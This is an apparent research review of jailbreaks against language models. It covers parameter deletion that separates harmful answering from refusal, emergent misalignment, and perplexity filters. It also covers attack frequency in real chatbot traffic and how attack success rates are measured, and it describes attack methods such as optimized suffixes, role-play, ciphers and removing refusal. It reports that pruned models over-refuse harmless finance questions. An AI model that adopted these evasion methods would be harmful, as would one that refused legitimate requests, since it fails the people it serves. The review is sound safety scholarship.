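Filtering training data works better for some kinds of harm than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model may even need some exposure to abuse to learn to avoid it. If they are right, a filtered model under attack might still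 agree to a dangerous request but give a useless answer.

Developers also have to find the dangerous text before the model learns from it. *DETER* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford's filtering worked less well when it began later in training. Ordinary training does nothing to keep dangerous knowledge in one place. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to handle imperfect labels by guiding that knowledge into dedicated parameters during pretraining, so that developers can remove those parameters afterwards.

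Commercial developers have started to filter their training data, but they publish few details. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports that removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, without harming useful abilities. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. When a filtered model gives a poor answer to an attack prompt, the attack may have lowered its competence, or the model may never have known the answer. To tell which, researchers would need to measure what the model knows when it isn't refusing.

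## Does harmful answering depend on parameters of its own?

A model gets its dangerous knowledge from pretraining, and a largely separate mechanism produces refusals. When refusal fails, some part of the network generates the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether this part is separate from the parts used for other tasks. Deleting between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of the parameters in three open models sharply reduced harmful answers under attack and preserved most other abilities. This is the strongest evidence so far that harmful answers have a distinct mechanism, but it doesn't imply that they are rare.

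### Finding the parameters that support harmful answers

A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Orgad and colleagues first collected harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. For each answer they computed the loss, L = −log p(answer | request), which is small when the answer is probable. They then gave every parameter w a score:

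score = w × ∂L/∂w

The second factor is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero, which changes the loss by roughly the score with its sign reversed. If w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.04, the score is −0.02, so deleting w raises the loss by about 0.02 and makes the answer about 2% less probable. Parameters whose average score over 412 requests is strongly negative support harmful answers.

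Many of these parameters also help the model write grammatical sentences. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored every parameter again on ordinary instructions and answers, ignoring the sign, and excluded those with the largest effects. They then deleted the top-scoring parameters that remained. They call this procedure Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP).

The scores are approximations, used only to choose which parameters to delete. The causal evidence comes from running the altered model on requests that weren't used to make that choice. If harmful answers become rarer, they must have depended on the deleted parameters. Orgad and colleagues also deleted random parameters of similar size from the same parts of the network, and this changed almost nothing. Deleting the next-highest-scoring parameters reduced harm, but less than deleting the top ones, especially under the strongest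 attack.

### What the deletion changed

The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully harmful), before and after the deletion.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 harmful examples in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
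| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Some of this improvement came from extra refusals, because the altered models often went back to refusing even when given a harmful opening. The hardest test therefore removed the refusal mechanism as well as supplying the opening. On this test, Llama scored 0.67 before the deletion and 0.35 after it. After the deletion, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. Many of the altered models' answers were repetitive or incoherent, but Llama and the larger Qwen model kept a good deal of harmful ability.

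Llama's results also suggest that a prompt with many examples can partly make up for the missing parameters. With four examples, the altered model scored 0.004, compared with 0.133 for the original. With 16 examples, it scored 0.245, compared with 0.218, so removing the parameters no longer lowered the score.

The parameters were not specific to one kind of harm. For example, Orgad and colleagues selected parameters using requests about malware, excluding requests that also involved the kind of harm they planned to test. Deleting these parameters sharply reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm too. The sets selected for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially with one another, but hardly at all with a set selected for answering trivia questions.

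B-TAP could not separate factual knowledge in the same way. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the parameters that most supported correct trivia answers, harmful answers declined at roughly the same rate as trivia accuracy. B-TAP therefore doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to. But trivia draws on knowledge of almost everything, so harmful answering could easily look unusual beside it. A narrow harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would be a better comparison.

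### Safety training makes the parameters easier to separate

Orgad and colleagues repeated the deletion on models at different stages of training. They measured how far they could reduce the harm score after a harmful opening while losing at most 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was 57.2% in the base model and 94.9% in the aligned one.

The developers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, published versions from each stage of its training, so the change can be followed step by step:

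| Stage of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction in harm | Reduction with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, the deletion worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so it lost most of its effect when the model no longer refused. From preference training onward, the deletion also made the model worse at writing harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues call this change mechanistic compression, meaning that harmful answers come to depend on a smaller set of parameters that other abilities don't need.

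The limit of 10 points is generous for a model that answers only 33% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly. With a limit of 5 points and refusal removed, the reductions were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8% for the last three stages. The reduction still jumps at preference training, but the separation is less complete.

Safety training is the most likely cause, though Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the training. Each OLMo version has had more training of every kind than the one before. Learning to follow instructions is probably not enough, because a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training showed a reduction of only 39.7% with refusal removed. Model size also matters. The deletion could not separate harmful answers from other abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in one with 7 billion it did so only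 with significant damage to those abilities.

Base and aligned models do not always differ sharply. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B showed a 97.2% reduction, about the same as its aligned version, but it already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that three other base models refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests, and that each had a refusal circuit containing less than 1% of its parameters. Safety training may therefore strengthen a division that began in pretraining, perhaps because the pretraining text included refusals.

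### Producing harm, refusing it and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues found that a model's ability to give harmful answers and its ability to refuse can be impaired separately. When they deleted the parameters that support harmful answers, Llama's harm score after a harmful opening fell from 0.55 to 0.04, while its refusal rate on plain requests rose from 85% to 99%. When they deleted parameters that support refusal, the refusal rate fell to 11% or less and the model gave harmful answers fluently. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, as when one injury impairs speech but spares comprehension and another does the reverse. It is better evidence of separate mechanisms than either result alone, because it rules out the possibility that one ability is just more fragile than the other.

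The models also kept most of their ability to recognise harm and explain it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of Llama's explanations of why requests were harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. But the altered models refused almost every request for an explanation, so the researchers had to supply the first words of the explanations. Llama still identified the harmful requests, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

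The ability to recognise harmful requests was less independent of refusal. Qwen2.5-14B identified 99% of harmful requests as harmful before the researchers deleted its refusal parameters, and 18% or 63% afterwards, depending on how they selected those parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, although deleting parameters can damage several abilities at once.

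Orgad and colleagues also looked for the smallest run of neighbouring layers where deletion worked as well as it did across the whole network. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough in models with 32 to 64 layers. For harmful answers, deletion had to cover half the layers in Llama, and no run of half the layers was enough in either Qwen model. This is consistent with a refusal gate at one point in the network and a more widely spread process that writes the answer.

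Other evidence is mixed on where in a model refusal and harmful answering are located. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved parameters from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts and found that one block of middle layers transferred refusal best. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no compact set of components that controlled refusal in the models it tested. Ganguli and Moraffah attributed harmful answers mainly to late layers, though on weak evidence.

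### The knowledge survives the deletion

Further training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the altered models' ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples can't teach a model the facts it needs to answer hundreds of requests about malware, privacy violations and other harms, so most of that knowledge must have survived. The training presumably gave the models a new way to use it.

The recovery was incomplete, and the usual judge's scores overstated it. Orgad and colleagues asked another language model to rate each answer's usefulness to someone with malicious aims, from 1 to 10. After the same training, and when given a harmful opening, the original models had a median rating of 9. The altered models got more ratings between 1 and 4 than the originals did, often for answers that looked like instructions but had no usable detail. The deletion may have removed some knowledge, or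 30 examples may have been too few to restore full access to it.

### Emergent misalignment uses different parameters

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. For example, a model trained to give risky financial advice might recommend something dangerous to a user who says they are bored. Orgad and colleagues studied bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice as the narrow areas.

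For each area, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 bad examples and had it answer 1,000 further questions. They used these answers to select parameters, deleted those parameters from the original model, and trained it on the same bad examples. The altered model learned the narrow behaviour as well as an unaltered one, but the behaviour spread much less to other subjects. In most cases, deleting parameters selected with one kind of bad advice also limited the spread after training on another.

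These parameters differ from the ones that support harmful answers to requests, whose deletion reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less. An earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* proposed that compression explains emergent misalignment, because narrow training would disturb a mechanism common to all kinds of harm. The later experiments count against that explanation and suggest that a model has at least two partly separate ways of producing harmful text, one for complying with harmful requests and one for giving bad answers to innocent questions.

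Blocking the main mechanism behind harmful answering may not prevent it permanently. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment by restricting changes to selected internal features during training. The misalignment returned with longer training, apparently because the model learned it in a way the restriction did not block.

### How specific are these parameters to harm?

Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected parameters are necessary for harmful answering, not that they are sufficient. If they keep only those parameters and delete the rest, the model stops working altogether. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, which the model uses for everything else. The selected parameters are therefore one essential part of a process mostly shared with ordinary answering. By contrast, the refusal circuits in *SafeEvo* could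 produce refusals without the rest of the model.

The deletion also affected responses to harmless requests. Among the standard tests, instruction following suffered most, partly because the altered models refused too often. The effect was much larger on requests close to those that models learn to refuse. On harmless questions about finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered most of them, but it apologised first in 73.0% of cases, which it had never done before. At least some of the deleted parameters must therefore help the models answer sensitive questions, including legitimate ones.

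A related experiment shows how standard tests can miss such a function. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) applied B-TAP to sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's false beliefs. They deleted 1,000 parameters from each of two open models, choosing them with examples in which the models had given in to a mistaken user. Sycophancy fell on new questions and new wordings, and scores on general tests changed little. By the standards of the harm study, these results would suggest a distinct mechanism for sycophancy.

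But the altered models had also become less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, even when the corrections were right. Shapira and colleagues then selected parameters using only examples in which the models followed a reliable source, with no user opinion in the prompt. About a third of these 1,000 parameters had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the overlap between the two behaviours was large but well short of complete. The supposed sycophancy parameters partly supported the useful ability to revise an answer in the light of new information, which the general tests had not measured.

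The same could be true of harmful answers. The parameters might help a model carry on with any request it has some tendency to refuse, as the results on financial advice suggest. Extra refusal can't fully explain the fall in harm scores, because the scores also fell when the models were unable to refuse. A good test would remove the refusal mechanism and use harmless tasks that closely resemble harmful ones, such as writing a villain's dialogue or explaining how a historical poisoning was detected.

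### Studies that found no separate region

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its aligned version to find the change that alignment made. They then split this change into directions, ranked the directions by how much of the change each accounted for, and asked whether the top ones were specifically related to safety.

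They then trained the aligned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those leading directions. The directions captured about the same share of both changes, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. Keeping that part also made the mathematics training more effective and the harmful training more harmful than keeping an equally large part along random directions. In another test, where the training data was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, removing the leading directions from the resulting change reduced both harm and mathematical ability.

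Ponkshe and colleagues also found that, in aligned models, the directions changed by harmful training overlapped more with those changed by mathematics training than with those changed by alignment. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced heavily overlapping activations. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

The results of Ponkshe and colleagues conflict less with those of Orgad and colleagues than they seem to. A direction combines changes to a great many parameters, so the tiny share of parameters that Orgad and colleagues deleted could be scattered across directions that the model also uses for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for what makes a model safe, whereas Orgad and colleagues looked for what lets it answer harmfully. Ponkshe and colleagues also used small models, and Orgad and colleagues found little separation, or separation with side effects,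 in Qwen models of that size. Still, neither study offers much help to a developer who hopes to keep a model safe by shielding a few directions from further training.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, examined single parameters and neurons, which makes the comparison closer. They ran published methods for finding "safety regions" on ten different sets of harmful requests. If a model has one such region, the methods should find it from every set. The share of selected parameters or neurons common to all ten sets was between 0.28 and 0.72 for most methods and models. When they excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, much as B-TAP does, the share fell to between 0.14 and 0.37.

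Agreement across ten sets is a demanding standard. If a stable region existed and each run found any given parameter in it 90% of the time, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would appear in all ten sets. The low figures are therefore compatible with a real region that the methods find imperfectly, but they are still a reason not to treat any particular list of parameters as the mechanism. They also concern parameters that support refusals, and nobody has yet run the same ten-way test on the parameters behind harmful answers.

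### A distinct mechanism can still produce the usual answer

Whether harmful answers depend on parameters of their own is a separate question from how often a model gives them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model complies with a plain harmful request 1% of the time and with an attack prompt 90% of the time, and that 80% of its compliant answers are harmful in both cases. Suppose deleting a few parameters then cuts that share to 5% but doesn't change how often the model refuses.

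| | Harm probability, plain request | Harm probability, attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.008 | 0.72 |
| After the deletion | 0.0005 | 0.045 |

The deletion makes harmful answers 16 times rarer in both contexts, although before it they were rare in one and typical in the other. The reduction alone therefore doesn't show whether harmful answers were originally rare or typical.

A set of parameters can be tiny and still contribute to nearly everything a model writes. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters depend critically on a few individual weights, although deleting the largest weights in some other models did no damage.

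Only the original models, before the deletion, can show how common harmful answers are. With a harmful opening and the 30 training examples, at least half of their answers were rated 9 or 10 for usefulness to an attacker, so harmful answers were clearly the usual output. Under the attacks that changed only the prompt, the original models' average harm scores stayed below 0.5, so harmful answers may have been the less likely outcome on many requests.

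The results therefore support the separate-mode reading as a claim about the process inside the model, but not the strict version, in which harmful answers stay improbable even on a working attack prompt. In the OLMo models, preference training made the parameters behind harmful answers much easier to isolate without making the answers any less harmful. With refusal removed and a harmful opening supplied, the models scored 0.60 for harm before preference training and 0.64 after it.

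## What does an elicited answer show about the model in ordinary use?

A jailbroken answer shows how a model responds to one prompt, so what it implies about ordinary use depends on how often people send similar prompts. The experiments described so far can't measure that frequency, because researchers chose the prompts. The few public counts of real traffic, mostly from 2023, suggest that one or two conversations in a hundred involved a jailbreak attempt. At that rate, jailbreaks cause most of the harmful answers from a model that almost always refuses direct harmful requests, but not from one that often answers them.

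### Could an attack prompt pass for ordinary text?

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested whether attack prompts look like text that people write. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. This gives the probability of a token given the one before it:

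P(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

The test adds one to the count of every pair of tokens, so that pairs missing from the collection do not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a passage is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs, where P is the probability that the second token follows the first. If every token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following the one before it, the perplexity is 1,000. The test slides a window of eight tokens, or seven pairs, along the prompt and rejects the prompt if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276. This limit was chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

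Suppose common pairs have a probability of one in a hundred and strange pairs one in a million. A window with four strange pairs and three common ones has a perplexity of about 19,000 and passes the test. If five of the seven pairs are strange, the perplexity is about 72,000 and the test rejects the prompt. The test therefore rejects only text made up largely of pairs that almost never occur.

The near-gibberish prompts found by computer search did fail. The test blocked nearly all the successful prompts from GCG and from PRS, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. It had little effect on PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST, which favour readable text, but those attacks succeeded less often in the first place. Boreiko and colleagues then changed each attack so that it used only prompts that pass. The table gives average success rates over ten models:

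| Attack | Without the test | Changed to pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

An attack can succeed without bizarre text, although an unrestricted search tends to produce it. A stricter limit on unusual text has a larger effect. When the limit was strict enough to reject 5% of ordinary text, PRS had a success rate of around 25% at most on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% under the usual limit.

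A prompt that nobody would write can still pass the test, because every neighbouring pair in it can be common. The test can also reject prompts that people would send. It rejected 0.3% of harmful requests in English but 29.0% of the same requests in German and 68.7% in Finnish, because the collection was mostly English.

### How often do people send attack prompts?

*WildChat* (2024) collected conversations from an anonymous public chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) puts the total at 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Fewer than 1,300 users sent the seven most prominent attack prompts, which appeared 9,845 times. If each use was in a different conversation, just under 1% of conversations contained one.

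Many of these prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. A prompt that almost nobody would write can become common once someone posts it, so its probability as English text is a poor guide to how often a chatbot will receive it.

The seven widely copied prompts succeeded between 15.8% and 71.2% of the time, where success meant that at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged the answer. The average, weighted by use, was about 52%, which counts against the strict separate-mode reading. But the classifiers look for offensive or explicit language, and one of them labelled 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, so the figures provide little evidence about dangerous technical instructions.

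Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 10,166 opening messages sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, over two weeks in spring 2023. They classed 7.10% of the messages as toxic. About a quarter of these, or 1.75% of all the messages, were jailbreak attempts.

Both services may have attracted more misuse than usual, because people could use them anonymously and users had shared links to the *WildChat* service on Reddit. But the count covered only seven known prompts, so it missed all the others. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, explain that privacy restrictions prevent researchers from testing on the large providers' traffic. They also consider attacks that need a computer search less prevalent than human-written ones, because such attacks cost more and take more expertise.

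More recently, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes harmless requests on sensitive topics and excludes any attacks the safeguards missed, so it is not a count of attacks.

### How attacks and plain requests add up

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.2% of plain harmful requests and to 90% of attack prompts, and that one harmful request in 1,000 is an attack. Among 1,000 harmful requests, the 999 plain ones produce about 2.0 harmful answers on average and the one attack produces 0.9. Plain requests then account for about two thirds of the harmful answers, even though an attack is 450 times as likely as a plain request to produce a harmful answer.

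In general, if a share q of harmful requests are attacks, and the harm probabilities are p on plain requests and a on attacks, the share of harmful answers that come from plain requests is

(1 − q)p / [(1 − q)p + qa]

The two sources contribute equally when q/(1 − q) = p/a. In the example, that happens when about one harmful request in 450 is an attack. The result is very sensitive to all three numbers:

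| Attacks per 1,000 harmful requests | Harm probability, plain | Harm probability, attack | Harmful answers from plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 246 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 246 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 42% |

The figure of 246 is the proportion of attacks among the toxic messages in *ToxicChat*. The last row combines it with the 12% rate measured for Llama 3.1 8B on plain HarmBench requests and a success rate close to the average in *WildChat*. No single service produced all three numbers, so the row only illustrates how a less cautious model changes the result. As developers make models respond more safely to plain requests, attacks account for a growing share of the remaining harm, even if they become no more common or effective.

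*WildChat* allows a rough check against real use. At least one classifier flagged 6.58% of its chatbot messages. It contains over a million conversations, each with at least one chatbot message, so more than 65,000 messages were flagged. The seven best-known attack prompts directly produced about 5,100 of these, or less than 8%. Some of the rest must have come from other attacks or from later messages in conversations that began with one, but many may have come from users who simply asked for sexual content.

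### Why attack success rates are poor estimates of everyday behaviour

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Researchers have to define that probability by specifying which harmful goals attackers have, how common each goal is, what counts as success, and what the attacker can do. The rate of harmful output in everyday use is a different quantity, because it depends on what users ask. A HarmBench success rate weights every request in the benchmark equally, although some may be common in practice and others very rare.

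Some of the requests may also not be harmful. One widely used comparison of jailbreaks reported that models answered 31% to 52% of its "harmful" requests without any attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Answering such questions is normal behaviour, but the test counts it as a failure.

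Judge errors also distort comparisons between attacks and plain requests. Let α be the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers under attack is 90%, the measured rate will be about 81%, slightly too low. If the true rate on plain requests is 0.2%, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, roughly six times the true rate. The judge's errors would make the model's behaviour in the two situations look more similar than it is.

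Authors also choose which version of an attack to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. They tried PAIR with nine combinations of template and number of rounds, and they tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a made-up cipher.

| Attack and model | Best setting | Average over settings | Succeeded under any setting |
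|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

For the cipher attack on Mistral-7B, a paper could accurately report 16%, 81% or 100%. Maple and colleagues propose publishing all three kinds of figure, together with a measure of how unrepresentative the best setting is:

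(best rate − average rate) / best rate

The best result is 0.80, for the cipher attack on Mistral-7B, which is about five times the average. The average isn't typical of real attackers either, because it weights every setting equally, whereas people tend to copy whatever works.

Maple and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that different settings succeed on different requests. Part of the increase may come from having more tries. If every request to Llama had the same 2.7% chance on each of 36 independent tries, the attack would succeed at least once on 63% of them, more than the 43% observed.

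The developer's system prompt can matter even more than the attacker's settings. AutoDAN got harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B 71% of the time in the sampling study by Beyer and colleagues, but 2% in a study by Boreiko and colleagues. Both studies used HarmBench requests, but Boreiko's team gave every model a system prompt with safety instructions. The two studies also used different versions of the attack, so the system prompt may not explain the whole gap.

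### What developers report

Current safety reports separate ordinary from adversarial tests, but even the ordinary tests usually don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of conversations based on real use, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

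The card reports two kinds of jailbreak test in a separate section. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as safe only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. Both test the model without the classifiers that protect the public service, so a user of the service would find it harder to get the same answers.

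OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests on cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't mean that users got harmful help in 8.5% or 41% of conversations. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage if those tests, like the fixed set in the system card, include prompts chosen because they worked on its predecessors.

Rates in monitored use are available for some other behaviours. Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions, which Claude Mythos 5.1 took to finish a user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The same kind of measurement for harmful answers would be much closer to the rate used in the averaging formula, though it would still depend on a classifier to find those answers.

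### When people disagree about what counts as an attack

The distinction between attacks and ordinary requests became a public policy issue in June 2026. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a widely shared jailbreak drew regulators' attention. But Willison (2026) cites the security specialist Kate Moussouris as confirming that this "jailbreak" was a request to fix code.

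The two descriptions of the prompt lead to different conclusions about ordinary use. If the prompt was an attack, the output shows what a determined person could get from the model. If it was a normal programming request, many users could get similar output without trying to evade anything. In that case, the output might also be legitimate even though an attacker could use it, because fixing a security flaw usually requires finding it first.

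The dispute doesn't determine whether Fable 5 could be jailbroken in other ways. Hall, writing for the security firm 0DIN, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on it from the first day.

### What jailbreaks imply about a model's character

People would disagree about what a jailbroken answer reveals even if they had perfect data on the model's traffic. Some think it shows that training instilled the wrong rule. Others think the prompt merely selected another character, or that the answer is evidence of what the model can do, not what it tends to do.

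The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues for the first view. It considers only obviously harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. A model's training text makes clear that people condemn helping with these. Nobody rewarded the model for helping, and its developer has strong commercial reasons to prevent it. A person who understood the rule against helping to cause serious harm would apply it whatever the language or format of the request. Because changing the language or format can stop a model from refusing, the essay concludes that the model learned narrower rules that happened to give the right refusals in training.

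Zhao and colleagues' findings support this for computer-generated suffixes, which rarely hid the harm from the model. The argument is weaker for persuasion, which often hid it. A commenter on the essay argues that in such cases the assistant has been deceived about the facts. If the attacker's story were true, answering might be right. The commenter takes the success of a false moral justification as evidence that the model has learned a moral system but is gullible, since it could only work on a model that gives some weight to moral reasons.

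Newer models also seem to apply their rules more widely. Hall counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, though the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. OpenAI found that Astra resisted prompts from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training. The essay anticipates such progress but argues that success after years of trial and error would not show that the right rule was easy to instil.

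On this view, a jailbreak matters for ordinary use because everyday requests can also differ from the training examples. Angell and colleagues' study of paraphrases found such cases, in which an innocent rewording greatly raised the probability of harm. A narrow rule would explain that result, although it is hard to say how often real users use such wordings.

On the second view, the model has no single character for an attack to expose. *Stop calling it "jailbreaking" ChatGPT*, an early online essay, points out that a model trained on all kinds of text can produce all kinds of text. Safety training makes one character, the careful assistant, very stable. An attack moves the model far enough from that character for another to appear. On this view, the new character is no more the real one than the assistant is, so a hostile or reckless answer does not reveal what the model is really like.

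Attackers often use characters. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51.0% of the adversarial conversations used impersonation or fiction. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that jailbreak prompts shared online were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts, as measured by a separate language model. Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis links such changes of character to a measurable shift inside the model.

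But a role-play prompt can succeed without changing which character answers, since the assistant might accept the fiction as an excuse to comply. A change of character should also alter other traits, such as opinions and manner on unrelated subjects, which should mostly stay the same if the assistant has only been fooled. A change of character also does little to explain the effect of suffixes that describe no character. And a single bad character probably doesn't cause all bad behaviour, since emergent misalignment uses largely different parameters from compliance with harmful requests.

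In response to the essay on inner misalignment, the same commenter made a version of the persona argument, holding that only a character can be aligned or misaligned, not the model that plays it. Its author replied that users need the whole system to be safe, and that a well-behaved assistant is not enough if an attacker can easily replace it. This seems right for a company deciding whether to release a model, but the default assistant's behaviour matters much more for predicting how the model will treat an ordinary user.

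The third view separates capability from disposition. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" that a behaviour is possible, without measuring how common it is. One correct answer to a dangerous question can be enough to show that the behaviour is possible. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the leading developers' models, Davies distinguishes a single toxic remark from a universal jailbreak, a method that people can reuse to get accurate harmful information through a long series of requests. A universal jailbreak is much better evidence of a usable capability. Davies reports finding one for every frontier model tested, although finding them had become much harder.

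A correct answer doesn't always show that the model had already learned the facts, because the prompt may have supplied them, as it did for the filtered models studied by O'Brien and colleagues. A fluent but wrong answer is even weaker evidence of what the model had learned.

Capability and disposition are also hard to separate. A model that complies with a certain attack prompt nine times out of ten has a strong disposition to comply with that prompt. Calling the result "mere capability" is reasonable only if such prompts are rare or hard to find. A commenter on the essay about inner misalignment makes a similar point with passwords. Every locked system has some input that opens it, and its security depends on how hard that input is to find. Jailbreaks that anyone can copy from a website are much better evidence of what ordinary users can get than jailbreaks that take experts weeks of work.
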